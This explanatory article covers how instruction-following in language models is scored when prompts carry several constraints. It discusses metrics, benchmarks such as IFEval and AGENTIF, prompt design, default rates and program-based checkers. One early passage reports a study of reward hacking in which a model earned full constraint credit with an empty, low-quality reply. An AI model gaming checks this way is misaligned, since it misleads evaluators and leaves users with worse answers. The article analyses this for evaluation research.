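# Measuring whether a language model follows prompts with several constraints

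## What is measured when a prompt carries several constraints

Instruction-following evaluation measures how fully a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, does what the prompt asks. Prompts often ask for several things at once. For example, a prompt might ask for one sentence about volcanoes, with "we" as the subject, in the past tense, containing a negation and a conjunction. A person can check one reply to this prompt in a few seconds, but checking thousands of replies from different models to different prompts requires a fixed procedure, and the final score depends on many choices in that procedure.

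Each requirement that a response can meet or miss is a *constraint*. The volcano prompt has five, covering topic, subject, tense, negation and conjunction. "One sentence" could count as a sixth, but it is simpler to treat it as the task itself, to which the five constraints attach. Suppose a model answers the prompt three times:

- A: "We hiked to the crater of the volcano, but we did not see any lava."
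- B: "We do not live near a volcano, but we visit one every summer."
- C: "The volcano erupted at night and buried the valley in ash."

Response B is in the present tense. Response C has "the volcano" as its subject and contains no negation. With 1 for a constraint met and 0 for one missed, the verdicts are:

| Response | Topic | Subject "we" | Past tense | Negation | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
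| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A table like this, with one row per response and one column per constraint, is called a *result table*. If prompts carry different constraints, each row has entries only in the columns that apply to it. Even this small table required a judgment call, because a strict reader might say that B is about someone's holidays and give it a 0 for topic.

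Three scores are common. The *constraint rate* is the share of all individual constraints met, pooled over all responses. Here it is 12 of 15, or 80%. The *prompt average* is the share of constraints met within each response, averaged over responses. The three responses score 100%, 80% and 60%, which average to 80%. The *full-compliance rate* is the share of responses that meet every constraint in their prompt. Only A does, so the rate is one in three. The constraint rate and the prompt average agree here because each response is scored on five constraints, but they can differ when some prompts carry more constraints than others.

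Programs and language models fill in large result tables. A *checker* is a program that decides whether a response meets one constraint, and a *judge* is a language model that makes the same decision. A short program can find the word "we", but establishing that "we" is the subject takes some grammatical analysis. Topic is a natural candidate for a judge, because a sentence can be about volcanoes without containing the word "volcano". *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly. It uses a program to decide whether a response includes certain keywords a given number of times, and a judge for requirements such as keeping up the persona of a tour guide, unless a simple program can settle them.

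### Adherence, quality and correctness

*Adherence* is the degree to which a response meets the constraints in its prompt, regardless of whether the text is good or true. "Mount Vesuvius buried Pompeii in AD 79" is a good, accurate sentence, but as an answer to the volcano prompt it meets only two of the five constraints, topic and tense. "We climbed Mount Everest, the tallest volcano on Earth, but we did not see any lava" meets all five, even though Everest is not a volcano. The result table has no column for accuracy, so this sentence gets the same row of 1s as response A.

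Models sometimes satisfy a constraint without properly answering the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) examines responses to IFBench, a 2025 test that adds program-checked constraints to ordinary requests. When one constraint called for exactly five numbers, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and got full credit. Three judging models, asked only how well the reply answered the underlying request, gave it an average of 2.00 out of 10. DeepSeek scored 9.33 on the same request without the constraint, so it was capable of a good answer.

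Yoon and colleagues compared leading models' answers to requests with and without an added constraint. All the models answered the bare requests well, but adding a constraint lowered the quality of their answers, and the largest drops came among the models that satisfied the most constraints. Some loss is expected because an awkward constraint can make a good answer harder to write, and the quality ratings come from language models with their own biases. Still, a ranking by adherence alone would have put some of the models that gave the worst answers near the top.

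There is some disagreement about whether to combine constraint following and task performance in one score. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) defines instruction following as satisfying the explicit constraints while still performing the task, which demands more than adherence alone. Its test asks a model to draft a document on a given topic, usually from an outline, and turns the required content into constraints too. These content constraints carry most of the weight in the score, so a perfectly formatted response with no real document in it scores close to zero. Yoon and colleagues instead score constraints and answer quality separately.

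The volcano prompt moves slightly toward the approach of Goldstein and colleagues by making topic one of its five constraints. However, "We did not sleep, but we ate" doesn't mention a volcano and still meets four of the five, scoring 80%, the same as response B. A single combined score is harder to inflate with empty text if content weighs heavily in it, which matters when developers also train on the score. For describing what a model does, two separate scores are probably easier to interpret, since a low combined score could come from bad formatting or a missing answer.

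### From trained classifiers to programs

The practice of scoring several attributes of a text and averaging the results is older than today's chat models. It comes from work on controllable text generation, in which researchers tried to make a model write, for example, a negative review of a Mexican restaurant in the past tense. The systems typically took these requirements as trained control signals rather than plain English instructions, but the measurement problem was much the same.

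Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, worked with restaurant reviews from Yelp. They trained one classifier to decide whether a generated review was positive or negative, and another to decide whether it concerned American, Mexican or Asian food. A separate tool determined the tense. They measured accuracy for each attribute as the share of texts in which it came out as requested, and used the mean of these accuracies as the headline figure. With three attributes, their own method's accuracies were 76.9% for sentiment, 62.7% for topic and 62.2% for tense, with a mean of 67.3%. When every text has the same attributes to meet, this mean is the constraint rate, computed one attribute at a time.

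The same experiments show how much such an average can hide. GeDi, one of the rival methods, uses a smaller auxiliary model to steer a model's choice of words. When controlling both sentiment and topic, it scored 99.5% on sentiment and 51.4% on topic, for an average of 75.4%, so at most about half of its texts can have had both attributes right. The texts were also barely readable. Huang and colleagues measured fluency separately by perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text badly, as it does with unnatural writing. GeDi's perplexity was 617, compared with 22 for their own method.

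The 99.5% figure is itself doubtful. Human raters, scoring from 1 to 5 how well each text expressed the requested sentiment, gave GeDi 1.67 on average and the new method 4.44, although the classifier had put GeDi well ahead. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, but the gap is very large. Huang and colleagues attribute GeDi's low ratings to its frequently garbled and ambivalent sentences. A classifier reports the category that a text most resembles, and a text can resemble a positive review without reading as praise to a person. The tense scores have a different weakness. The tool that scored the output had also labelled the training data, so repeating the tool's mistakes would not lower a model's score.

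Researchers continued to measure control this way after chat models arrived. In *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) added grammatical person to the list of attributes. They again defined control as the average accuracy across all attributes, and reported perplexity alongside it. They also tested two general-purpose models, LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT, with five examples in the prompt. Both averaged about 54%, while the best of the specially trained systems reached about 80%. ChatGPT's text was far more fluent, with a perplexity of 18 against 82. It is hard to tell from the averages how much of the difference in control came from the texts and how much from the tools that scored them.

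Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, got rid of the classifier. Their test, known as IFEval, uses only instructions that a simple program can verify. Human evaluation, they argued, is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and evaluation by another model is only as good as that model. They settled on 25 types of instruction, among them:

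- a minimum number of words or sentences
- a required or forbidden keyword
- a response entirely in lowercase
- no commas
- output in JSON, a standard data format
- a fixed closing phrase

Zhou and colleagues built the prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen instructions to each basic request. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to reword the remaining prompts so that a model could not do well merely by knowing one phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited the prompts one by one, ending with 541.

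Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the version of the test in a UK government software library, gives an example. The prompt asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. Three checkers run on the response and return a list of three true or false values, which forms one row of a result table. None of the checkers tests the topic, so a summary of a different page that met the three constraints would also pass.

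In the first published IFEval results, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the instructions and fully satisfied 76.9% of the prompts. The figures for Google's PaLM 2 S, a smaller model, were 55.8% and 43.1%. Zhou and colleagues call these measures instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, which correspond to the constraint rate and the full-compliance rate. They also give a more lenient version of each, which doesn't penalize things like stray formatting marks. Anyone comparing IFEval scores needs to know which measure was used, because GPT-4's instruction-level and prompt-level scores were almost seven points apart.

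IFEval's checks are more certain, but they leave out several of the requirements in the volcano prompt. Of those requirements, the 25 types fully cover only the number of sentences, which the table above left out. They can require the word "we" to appear, but not to be the subject. They don't cover grammatical negation, or tense and topic, which the earlier researchers had tried to score with imperfect tools. A high IFEval score is therefore good evidence that a model follows constraints on length, layout and wording, but only indirect evidence that it would follow a prompt like the one on volcanoes.

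Recent models usually score high on IFEval. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 95.9% for GPT-5, although its score fell by 18.3% when a prompt counted as passed only if the model handled all ten slight variants of it. *OpenCompass* (2026), a platform that tests many models, lists GPT-5 at 94.6%, Kimi-K2.5 at 93.9%, GLM-5 at 93.2% and Gemini 3 Pro at 92.8%, which puts four developers within two points of one another. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller and cheaper model, reaches 90.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the same platform lists GPT-5 nano at 11% and Gemini 3 Pro at 38%, so models that differ greatly in other respects now score almost the same on IFEval.

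By November 2026, a Liquid AI model with only 1.7 billion parameters was among the top models on the LLM Reference's *IFEval* leaderboard, at 96.7%. Small models may have become good at this kind of instruction, but developers have also had years to train on it, and Goldstein and colleagues point out that the checkers are public and make convenient training signals. Either way, a difference of a point or two near the top means little, particularly as many entries do not show whether the score is the share of individual instructions followed or of whole prompts. Harder tests have followed. In the one by Xu and colleagues, the strongest of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of the program-checked tasks, none of which had more than three constraints.

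## Defining the constraints and building the test prompts

### Splitting a request into yes/no questions

A request has to be broken into yes-or-no questions before anyone can score a response to it. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this for 500 requests, with 2,250 questions in total, an average of 4.5 per request. One request calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews by ten customers, five positive and five negative, each starting with the word "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its eight questions include whether there are exactly ten reviews, whether every review is a single sentence, and whether the summary captures the overall sentiment. Small deviations count as a no, so a single two-sentence review fails the question on sentence length.

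Splitting a request this way helps people agree. Three experts assessed five models' responses to 50 of the requests, giving each response an overall mark from 1 to 5 and later answering the yes/no questions. Qin and colleagues then measured how often the experts agreed on which of two responses was better. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts reached 0.284 with overall marks and 0.532 with questions. The overall marks always came first, so familiarity with the responses may account for part of the improvement. The result is still plausible, because two people who both notice that a response has nine reviews instead of ten can easily disagree about whether it deserves a 3 or a 4.

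Some questions are no easier to answer than the original request. One of the simpler requests in InFoBench is for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of the questions for judging the response is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people have trouble agreeing on what "helpful" means.

*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) describes a good constraint as atomic, relevant and objective, meaning that it contains a single demand, it suits the task, and different people would judge it the same way. The test has 1,000 programming tasks with an average of seven constraints each. A language model extracted the constraints already present in each task and proposed new ones. Human annotators and the model then removed those that were redundant, vague or subjective. Two professional developers rated a random sample of constraints from 1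 to 5, and the average scores were 4.87 for atomicity, 4.92 for relevance and 4.82 for objectivity.

Doubtful constraints can get through the filter even with averages this high. For a program that manages a shop's inventory, the filter dropped a constraint requiring explanatory comments, on the grounds that nobody could check it objectively for every task. It kept one requiring the program to handle missing products "gracefully", which is also open to interpretation. Another constraint it kept required checking inputs both to prevent attacks and to preserve data integrity, which is arguably two constraints.

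The volcano prompt also needs more precise definitions than it first seems. In "We know that the volcano erupted", one verb is in the present tense and the other in the past. One workable set of definitions is:

| Constraint | Question | A borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Does the sentence say something about volcanoes? | "We visited a volcano last summer": yes |
| Subject "we" | Is "we" the subject of every main clause? | "We climbed, but the guide stayed behind": no |
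| Past tense | Is the verb of every main clause in the past tense? | "We know that the volcano erupted": no |
| Negation | Is there a negative word such as "not", "never" or "no"? | "We failed to reach the crater": no |
| Conjunction | Does a conjunction link two parts of the sentence? | "We climbed; however, we saw nothing": no |

Other definitions would be just as reasonable. A linguist might count "failed to" as a kind of negation, and many readers would accept "however" as a linking word, though grammars usually class it as an adverb. Evaluators should settle such cases before looking at any model's responses, because a decision made afterwards can favour one model, even if nobody intends it.

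### Chains, choices and conditions

A flat list of questions works if every requirement applies to the whole response, as in the volcano prompt. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) describes requests with more structure. In a *chain*, the model does several tasks in order, such as giving the year of the Mona Lisa, then the background to its creation, then its impact. In a *selection*, the task depends on a condition, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise. These structures can also nest, with one selection inside a branch of another.

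To see how common such requests are, Wen and colleagues sampled 300 everyday and 300 professional requests from a chat service with over a million daily users. Most everyday requests were simple, while the professional ones included choices and nested structures that earlier tests rarely covered. A test limited to flat lists of constraints may therefore be adequate for casual use but not for a company's customer service system.

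In a chain, one failure can cause others. If a model writes no hotel reviews, it can't summarize them, and the scoring rule has to specify whether that counts as one failure or several. For choices, the scoring rule also has to specify how to treat a constraint whose condition isn't met. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, often met this problem in instructions for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. One example is a constraint to include the keyword "paper" if the output exceeds 100 words. If the output is shorter, the constraint doesn't apply, and Qi and colleagues leave it out of the score.

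When the condition of a conditional constraint doesn't hold, leaving the constraint out of the score is better than counting it as met. Suppose 100 prompts contain the same conditional constraint, the condition holds in 20 of them, and the model complies in 8 of those. The model's success rate is 40%, but counting the other 80 prompts as successes would raise it to 88%. An untriggered constraint should have an empty cell in the result table.

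Conditional constraints were much harder for the models that Qi and colleagues tested. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, met 58.0% of plain constraints but only 35.1% of conditional ones. To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had failed and retested the models with the condition removed, so that the requirement always applied. The models then succeeded in over 30% of cases, which suggests that they had misjudged whether the condition held. In the remaining cases, they failed even without the condition.

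Empty cells don't record when a model applies a rule whose condition does not hold. An explicit alternative fixes this. If the prompt says to write in English when the painting shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise, one of the two requirements always applies. Conditions that depend on the prompt are also safer than conditions that depend on the response. With the 100-word rule, a model that always writes 90 words never has to include the keyword, so two models given the same prompts can be scored on different sets of constraints.

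AGENTIF also contains constraints that govern other constraints, for example by setting which of two rules has priority. About a quarter of its instructions include such a constraint. The list of questions for these instructions depends on how the rules interact, so going through the instruction sentence by sentence isn't enough to write it.

### Two meanings of "negation" and "conjunction"

Two of the terms in the volcano prompt are ambiguous. "Negation" can mean a sentence that contains a word like "not", or an order to leave something out, such as "do not mention lava". The first meaning requires checking that a word is present, and the second that a word is absent. "We did not see any lava" passes the first check but fails the second. Below, *negation* always has its grammatical sense, and an order to leave something out is a *negative constraint*.

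In the volcano prompt, "conjunction" has its usual meaning of a linking word, such as "and", "but" or "because". In logic, a conjunction is a statement that two things both hold, and Wen and colleagues use *And* in this sense to label several constraints that apply at once. Any prompt with two constraints contains a logical conjunction, so it would make no sense to score that as a separate constraint.

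A model can satisfy a negative constraint by writing nothing, so a test must pair it with something the model has to write. *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives each prompt a topic to cover and a related thing to avoid. In one example, the model has to continue a list of British citizens without mentioning any politician. GPT-3 broke this constraint by adding William Lamb, a former prime minister.

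Chen and colleagues called their test COGNAC and checked responses against two databases, WordNet, which arranges concepts in a hierarchy, and Wikidata, which stores facts about people and things. A response broke the constraint if it named someone the database listed as a politician. This check is quick and consistent, but it would miss a politician who wasn't in the database and would count a British citizen who wasn't in it as off topic.

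The main score in COGNAC is the share of responses that stay on topic and also avoid what the prompt forbids. The results on the Wikidata prompts show why both parts are necessary. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, met both requirements in 41.9% of responses, compared with 20.2% for GPT-3. Scoring only the negative constraint would have favored GPT-3, which broke it in 11.1% of responses, compared with 16.7% for InstructGPT. But only 25.2% of GPT-3's responses were on topic, compared with 52.5% of InstructGPT's. Both models are long out of date, but any test that scores only whether a model avoids forbidden content can mislead in the same way.

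The difficulty of a negative constraint depends on how likely the model is to write the forbidden text without it. Chen and colleagues accounted for this in the Wikidata prompts by forbidding whatever a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, was most likely to write. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured the effect directly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana wrote 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as one asking for the capital of France, and calculated the probability that the model would give that answer. Rana then added an instruction not to use the word and sampled 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all.

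When the word's original probability was below 20%, the model used it anyway in 5% of answers. When the original probability was 80% or more, this rose to 44%. A fitted curve gives the chance of a violation as

σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × *P*₀),

where *P*₀ is the original probability and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The curve runs from about 5% for a word the model would never have used to about 45% for one it was certain to use. It describes averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

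Rana tested a small model on one-word answers and found that telling it not to say a word sometimes made that word more likely, but that failures more often occurred because the instruction had too little effect. For each prompt's most likely answer, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. In most failures, it lowered the probability too little or barely changed it.

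Many of Rana's prompts also force a choice between adherence and correctness. If "Paris" is forbidden, the question about France's capital has no good one-word answer, so a model can comply only by giving a worse one. Such prompts are useful for studying how a model suppresses a word, but in a general test of instruction-following they would penalize models for answering correctly. By contrast, a prompt that forbids "lava" in a sentence about volcanoes leaves plenty of good answers.

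### Combining constraints into prompts

Tests commonly measure how adherence changes as prompts carry more constraints, and these tests should keep the underlying task the same. In AGENTIF, success rates generally fall as the number of constraints grows, but they also fall as instructions get longer, and the tasks differ. This makes it hard to tell how much of the decline comes from the number of constraints.

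The volcano prompt offers a cleaner design. The task is always to write one sentence, and each of the five constraints is either present or absent. That gives 2⁵ = 32 versions:

| Number of constraints | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of versions | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Versions containing any given constraint | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Each constraint appears in 16 of the 32 versions, and at each length all the constraints appear equally often. If the score drops from two constraints to four, this cannot be because the longer prompts contain a larger share of the difficult types. Repeating the design with other topics, pronouns and tenses makes the results less dependent on the volcano example. With many more than five constraints, there are too many versions to test them all, so the test has to use a random selection that keeps the types balanced.

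The wording of each constraint should also stay the same across the versions being compared. Otherwise, a difference in adherence could come from the wording. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a study of how playing a role affects a model's adherence, uses identical constraint sentences with and without the role, and none of them mentions the role. It is still a good idea to use several wordings, as IFEval does, provided that each one appears in every condition. Chen and colleagues used 35 templates and kept 29 of them for the final test.

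Position can also matter. Chen and colleagues tested their GPT-2 XL-based system on different layouts of the same Wikidata prompts. It succeeded in 32.6% of cases when the topic came before the examples in the prompt and the negative constraint came after them, but in only 11.4% when both came at the end. Layout made little difference on the WordNet prompts. Newer models may be less sensitive, but it is easy to rotate the order so that each constraint comes first, last and in between equally often.

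Wen and colleagues corrected a similar imbalance in their conditional prompts. The prompt writers had put the correct branch in some positions more often than others, so a model could have scored higher by favoring those positions. The team rewrote the conditions to produce several versions of each prompt, with the correct branch appearing equally often in each position.

A result can be impossible to interpret if the kinds of constraint are not balanced across the conditions being compared. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on rules in different places, such as the system prompt, project files and the user's own message. Agents followed 54.5% of the rules in user messages and at least 73.6% in each of the other places. But every rule in the user messages went against what models normally do, while only some of the rules in each of the other places did. As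 Huang and colleagues point out, the figures therefore do not show that models pay less attention to users.

Some constraints conflict with the prompt's topic or with each other. A ban on mentioning lava works in a prompt about volcanoes but not in one about lava flows. A list of forbidden pairs catches most conflicts, but some arise only among three or more constraints. For example, a two-word limit allows a prompt to require any two of the words "we", "not" and "volcano", but not all three. The surest check is to write a response that meets every constraint in the finished prompt.

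Developers who use the prompts to train or adjust a model may also want to set some combinations aside. For example, they might leave out every prompt that combines "we", the past tense and a negation, while keeping prompts with each of these separately. Good results on the missing combination would then show that the model can combine familiar constraints in a new way, an ability called compositional generalization. Zhong and colleagues built their 2024 test around this ability. When a commercial model's training data are secret, nobody outside the company can know which combinations are new to it, but keeping the prompts unpublished at least prevents developers from training on the test itself.

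### How filtering changes the score

Even careful construction leaves some prompts that no response can satisfy, and these unfairly lower every model's score. Wen and colleagues had annotators check one another's prompts and required each prompt to have at least one reasonable answer. Running a strong model on every prompt and discarding those it fails takes less work, but this also removes difficult prompts that can be satisfied.

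Suppose that 90 of 100 candidate prompts are solvable and that two models, X and Y, each solve 60 of them, including 45 that both solve. Both models score 67% on the solvable prompts. If the test's designers keep only the 60 prompts that X solves, X scores 100% and Y scores 75%. The filter raises both scores and creates a 25-point difference between equally capable models.

Filtering with several different models reduces this bias, because a prompt stays in if any of them solves it. Some bias remains because the filter still removes prompts that none of them solves, and those are the prompts that could distinguish a better model. A person can restore a disputed prompt by writing a valid answer to it. It also helps to report how many prompts the filter removed and to leave the filtering models out of the final ranking.

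Many test designers also remove prompts that are too easy. For *ReFormBench*, a test of formatting constraints, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) discarded the candidates on which a panel of ten models scored highest. Huang and colleagues chose 60 of 80 candidate tasks for Harness-IF, partly by difficulty and by how well they separated the models, and warn that this may favour tasks that happened to separate the models they tried. Such filters make it easier to tell good models apart, but a score of 60% on the remaining prompts does not mean that a model follows 60% of constraints in ordinary use, where easy requests are common.

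Several candidate prompts for the same forbidden word often passed the quality checks. Rana picked one at random rather than the one that made the word most likely, because the study was about the effect of that likelihood, and choosing prompts by it could have distorted the result.

### The default rate

A model can meet a constraint without having followed it. For example, many models would write a sentence about Pompeii in the past tense even without being told to. The *default rate* is how often a model's output meets a constraint when the prompt does not include it. Comparing this with the rate when the prompt does include the constraint shows how much difference the instruction made.

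Suppose a model uses the past tense in 60% of its sentences unasked and in 90% when asked, and includes a negation in 10% unasked and in 85% when asked. The model does better on the past tense if we compare only the rates when asked, but better on negation if we compare how much of the possible gain each instruction produced. Asking for the past tense raised its rate by 30 of a possible 40 points, or 75%, while asking for a negation raised its rate by 75 of a possible 90 points, or 83%.

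| Constraint | Unasked | Asked | Gain | Possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 40 points | 75% |
| Negation | 10% | 85% | 75 points | 90 points | 83% |

If *d* is the default rate and *a* is the rate when asked, the share achieved is (*a* − *d*) / (1 − *d*). It is 0 if the instruction changes nothing, 1 if the model always complies when asked, and negative if asking for something makes it less likely. The measure is unreliable when the default rate is very high. With a default rate of 98% and a rate of 99% when asked, the share achieved is 50%, but a one-point error in either rate could change it greatly. It is therefore best to report the share alongside the two original rates. A constraint that nearly every response meets anyway is a poor test of instruction-following.

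The default rate also depends on the rest of the prompt. A request for a negation might raise the default rate for conjunctions, since people often write "we did not see any lava, but...". So the fairest comparison removes one constraint and leaves the others in place. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) uses this approach in a training method, deleting the wording of one constraint at a time and calculating how the probability of a fixed response changes. The paper argues that testing each constraint alone would miss how constraints affect one another. The 32 versions of the volcano prompt already allow this comparison, because each of the 16 versions with a given constraint has a partner that differs only in lacking it.

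Another approach is to ask for opposite things. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives small language models the same input with two instructions, one to do a task in the usual way and one to do something else. A model that gives the usual answer both times has ignored the second instruction. The same idea works for tense. A model that ignores the instruction and writes in the past tense 60% of the time and in the present tense otherwise will score 60% on prompts that ask for the past and 40% on prompts that ask for the present. Its average will be 50%, whatever its default rate. A model that always complies will score 100% on both.

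Harness-IF applies the idea of a default to real coding work, though in a simpler form. Each of its 60 tasks gives an agent between 25 and 35 rules, such as a ban on creating extra documentation files. To find out which rules go against normal behaviour, Huang and colleagues had nine models carry out tasks without the rule. They labelled a rule if at least five of the nine behaved the same way. They then calculated each model's *against-prior accuracy*, its success rate on only the rules that oppose the usual behaviour.

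All 12 models in the main test did worse on against-prior rules, which oppose the default. Accuracy on these rules ranged from 66.1% to 78.6%, compared with 72.1% to 85.9% overall. The average gap was 5.8 points, but against-prior rules also make up about half of the overall score. Compared with the remaining rules alone, the gap is roughly 12 points. Every model also showed a gap when Huang and colleagues looked only at rules that a program could check.

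The ranking changed less. Claude Opus 4.7 came first on both measures, and three pairs of neighbours changed places:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Against-prior accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.1 have almost the same overall accuracy, but GLM-5.1 scores more than three points higher on the rules that oppose the default. However, overall differences between models ranked next to each other are too small to be statistically clear, so the changes in rank are weaker evidence than the gap found in all 12 models.

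Against-prior accuracy is an imperfect substitute for the default rate. It uses the same labels for every model, though models may have different habits. Only about 44% of the verdicts behind the measure use labels from the experiment with nine models, and most of the others rely on human judgment. A rule can also count as opposing the default when a large minority of models would have followed it anyway, so some successes are still coincidental. Rules that go against habit may also be harder for other reasons, such as requiring extra work, which would widen the gap too.

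Gao and colleagues first had each model answer 910 questions without formatting instructions to see whether it would use headings, bullet lists and other features by default. A constraint opposed a model's default if it forbade a feature in the model's original answer or required one that was missing. When Qwen3.6-27B received constraints one at a time, it met 86.8% of those that opposed its default and 91.3% of the others.

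The individual baselines also changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a full-compliance rate of 66.4%, slightly above Qwen3.6-27B's 65.5%. Gao and colleagues also calculated a stricter score for the constraints that opposed each model's default, crediting a constraint only if the model met it in every prompt where it occurred. On that score, Qwen3.6-27B led by 47.8% to 44.8%. However, the two models faced different sets of opposing constraints, and one set may have been harder. Each baseline is also a single answer, and it would take repeated answers to the same prompt to tell whether a model uses bullet lists every time or only half the time.

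## Checking topic and grammar by program

A checker needs a rule that a program can compute. The simplest rules search for words or letters, and for every constraint in the volcano prompt they make mistakes in both directions:

| Constraint | Simple rule | Wrongly passes | Wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Contains "volcano" or "lava" | "We did not buy the lava lamp" | "We climbed Etna before dawn" |
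| Subject "we" | Contains "we" between spaces | "The guide said that we were late" | "We'd reached the crater by noon" |
| Past tense | Contains a word ending in "-ed" | "We need a guide" | "We saw the lava" |
| Negation | Contains the letters "not" | "We noticed the lava" | "We didn't see any lava" |
| Conjunction | Contains "and", "but" or "because" | "We saw nothing but ash" | "We left when the ground shook" |

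Linguistic software removes many of these mistakes. A *part-of-speech tagger* labels each word with its grammatical category, such as noun, conjunction or past-tense verb. A *dependency parser* links each word to the one it depends on, so in "We climbed Etna" it links "we" to "climbed" and labels it as the subject. The free software library spaCy provides both. These tools are statistical models, though, and a checker built on them inherits their errors.

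### Topic

A longer word list helps a program check topic. It can include the names of volcanoes, so that "We climbed Etna before dawn" passes, and exclude phrases such as "lava lamp". But it still misses "The ground shook all night, and we fled when ash began to fall", which is clearly about an eruption. Adding "ash" to the list would fix this case but also accept sentences about fireplaces.

A topic classifier is a model trained on texts that people have sorted by subject. It can recognize that the sentence about falling ash is about volcanoes because the words together resemble those in other texts on the subject. Its errors depend on the categories it can choose from. If these are only volcanoes, cooking and sport, it will probably put a sentence about an earthquake under volcanoes. Training it on related subjects, such as earthquakes and mountaineering, reduces this error. It may also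 put "We fried eggs on the hot rocks of Etna" under cooking, an error that can be reduced by allowing a text to have several topics.

A judge can also check topic, but it too needs a rule for passing mentions. *From Rational Answers to Emotional Resonance* (2025), a study of emotional tone in model output, uses GPT-4o-mini to score each answer 1 if it touches on some of the topics in the question and 0 otherwise, then reports the share that score 1. Under that rule, the earlier response B, about visiting a volcano every summer, would pass.

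### "We" as the subject

A rule that uses a parser can follow the definition closely by finding the verb of each main clause and checking that its subject is "we". It correctly rejects "The guide said that we were late", because the main verb is "said" and its subject is "the guide".

A program that checks subjects can misjudge some sentences. In "We climbed the volcano and saw no lava", only "climbed" has a subject of its own, so the program has to treat "we" as the subject of "saw" too, or it will wrongly fail the sentence. spaCy also has a separate label for the subject of a passive verb, as in "We were driven to the crater", and a rule that looks only for the ordinary label will miss it. If the program finds further clauses by following conjunctions, it may overlook the second clause in "We climbed the volcano; the guide stayed behind" and wrongly pass the sentence.

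*Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses spaCy's parser to check whether two given words stand in a requested grammatical relation. It reports separately how often the words appear, how often the parser links them by the wrong relation, and how often the relation is right. A similar breakdown would be useful for "we", because a model that writes the word in 95% of its responses but makes it the subject in only 70% has a different problem from one that leaves it out.

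*CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026), a test of instruction-following in Brazilian Portuguese, checks grammatical person with lists of pronouns. A list gives the same result every time, and anyone can inspect it. But Portuguese speakers often leave out the subject pronoun because the verb ending shows the person. "Subimos o vulcão" can mean "We climbed the volcano" but contains no pronoun, so a pronoun list would miss it in a response that has to avoid the first person.

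Other constraints in CAPITU require words with certain endings, such as *-inho*, which usually marks a diminutive. The checker accepts any word with that ending, including *vinho*, which means "wine" and isn't a diminutive. Bonás and colleagues do this deliberately, and the checker matches the prompt, which also specifies the ending rather than a diminutive. If a prompt required the past tense and the checker looked for "-ed", the checker would be testing something the prompt didn't specify.

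### Past tense

A tagger can distinguish past-tense verbs such as "saw" from participles such as "seen", but the program also needs a rule for which verbs must be in the past tense. A simple rule that passes any sentence with a past-tense verb wrongly accepts the earlier example "We know that the volcano erupted". Requiring every verb to be in the past tense wrongly fails "We learned that magma rises because it is lighter than rock", where the main verb is in the past tense and the other verbs state a general fact.

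A parser solves both problems by picking out the main clauses, if the program also checks auxiliary verbs. In response A, "We hiked to the crater of the volcano, but we did not see any lava," the parser treats "see" as the main verb of the second clause, but "did" carries the tense. A rule that checked only "see" would wrongly fail the response.

Other auxiliaries make it less clear what counts as past tense. "We had climbed the volcano" is in the past, but grammars usually class "We have climbed the volcano" as a present form, the present perfect, even though it also describes a past event. In "We could see the crater", "could" refers to the past, but taggers commonly give it the same label as "can", so a search for past-tense labels would fail the sentence. "We set up camp below the volcano every summer" could be past or present, since "set" has the same form in both. Designers can accept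 such sentences or leave them out, as long as they do the same for every model.

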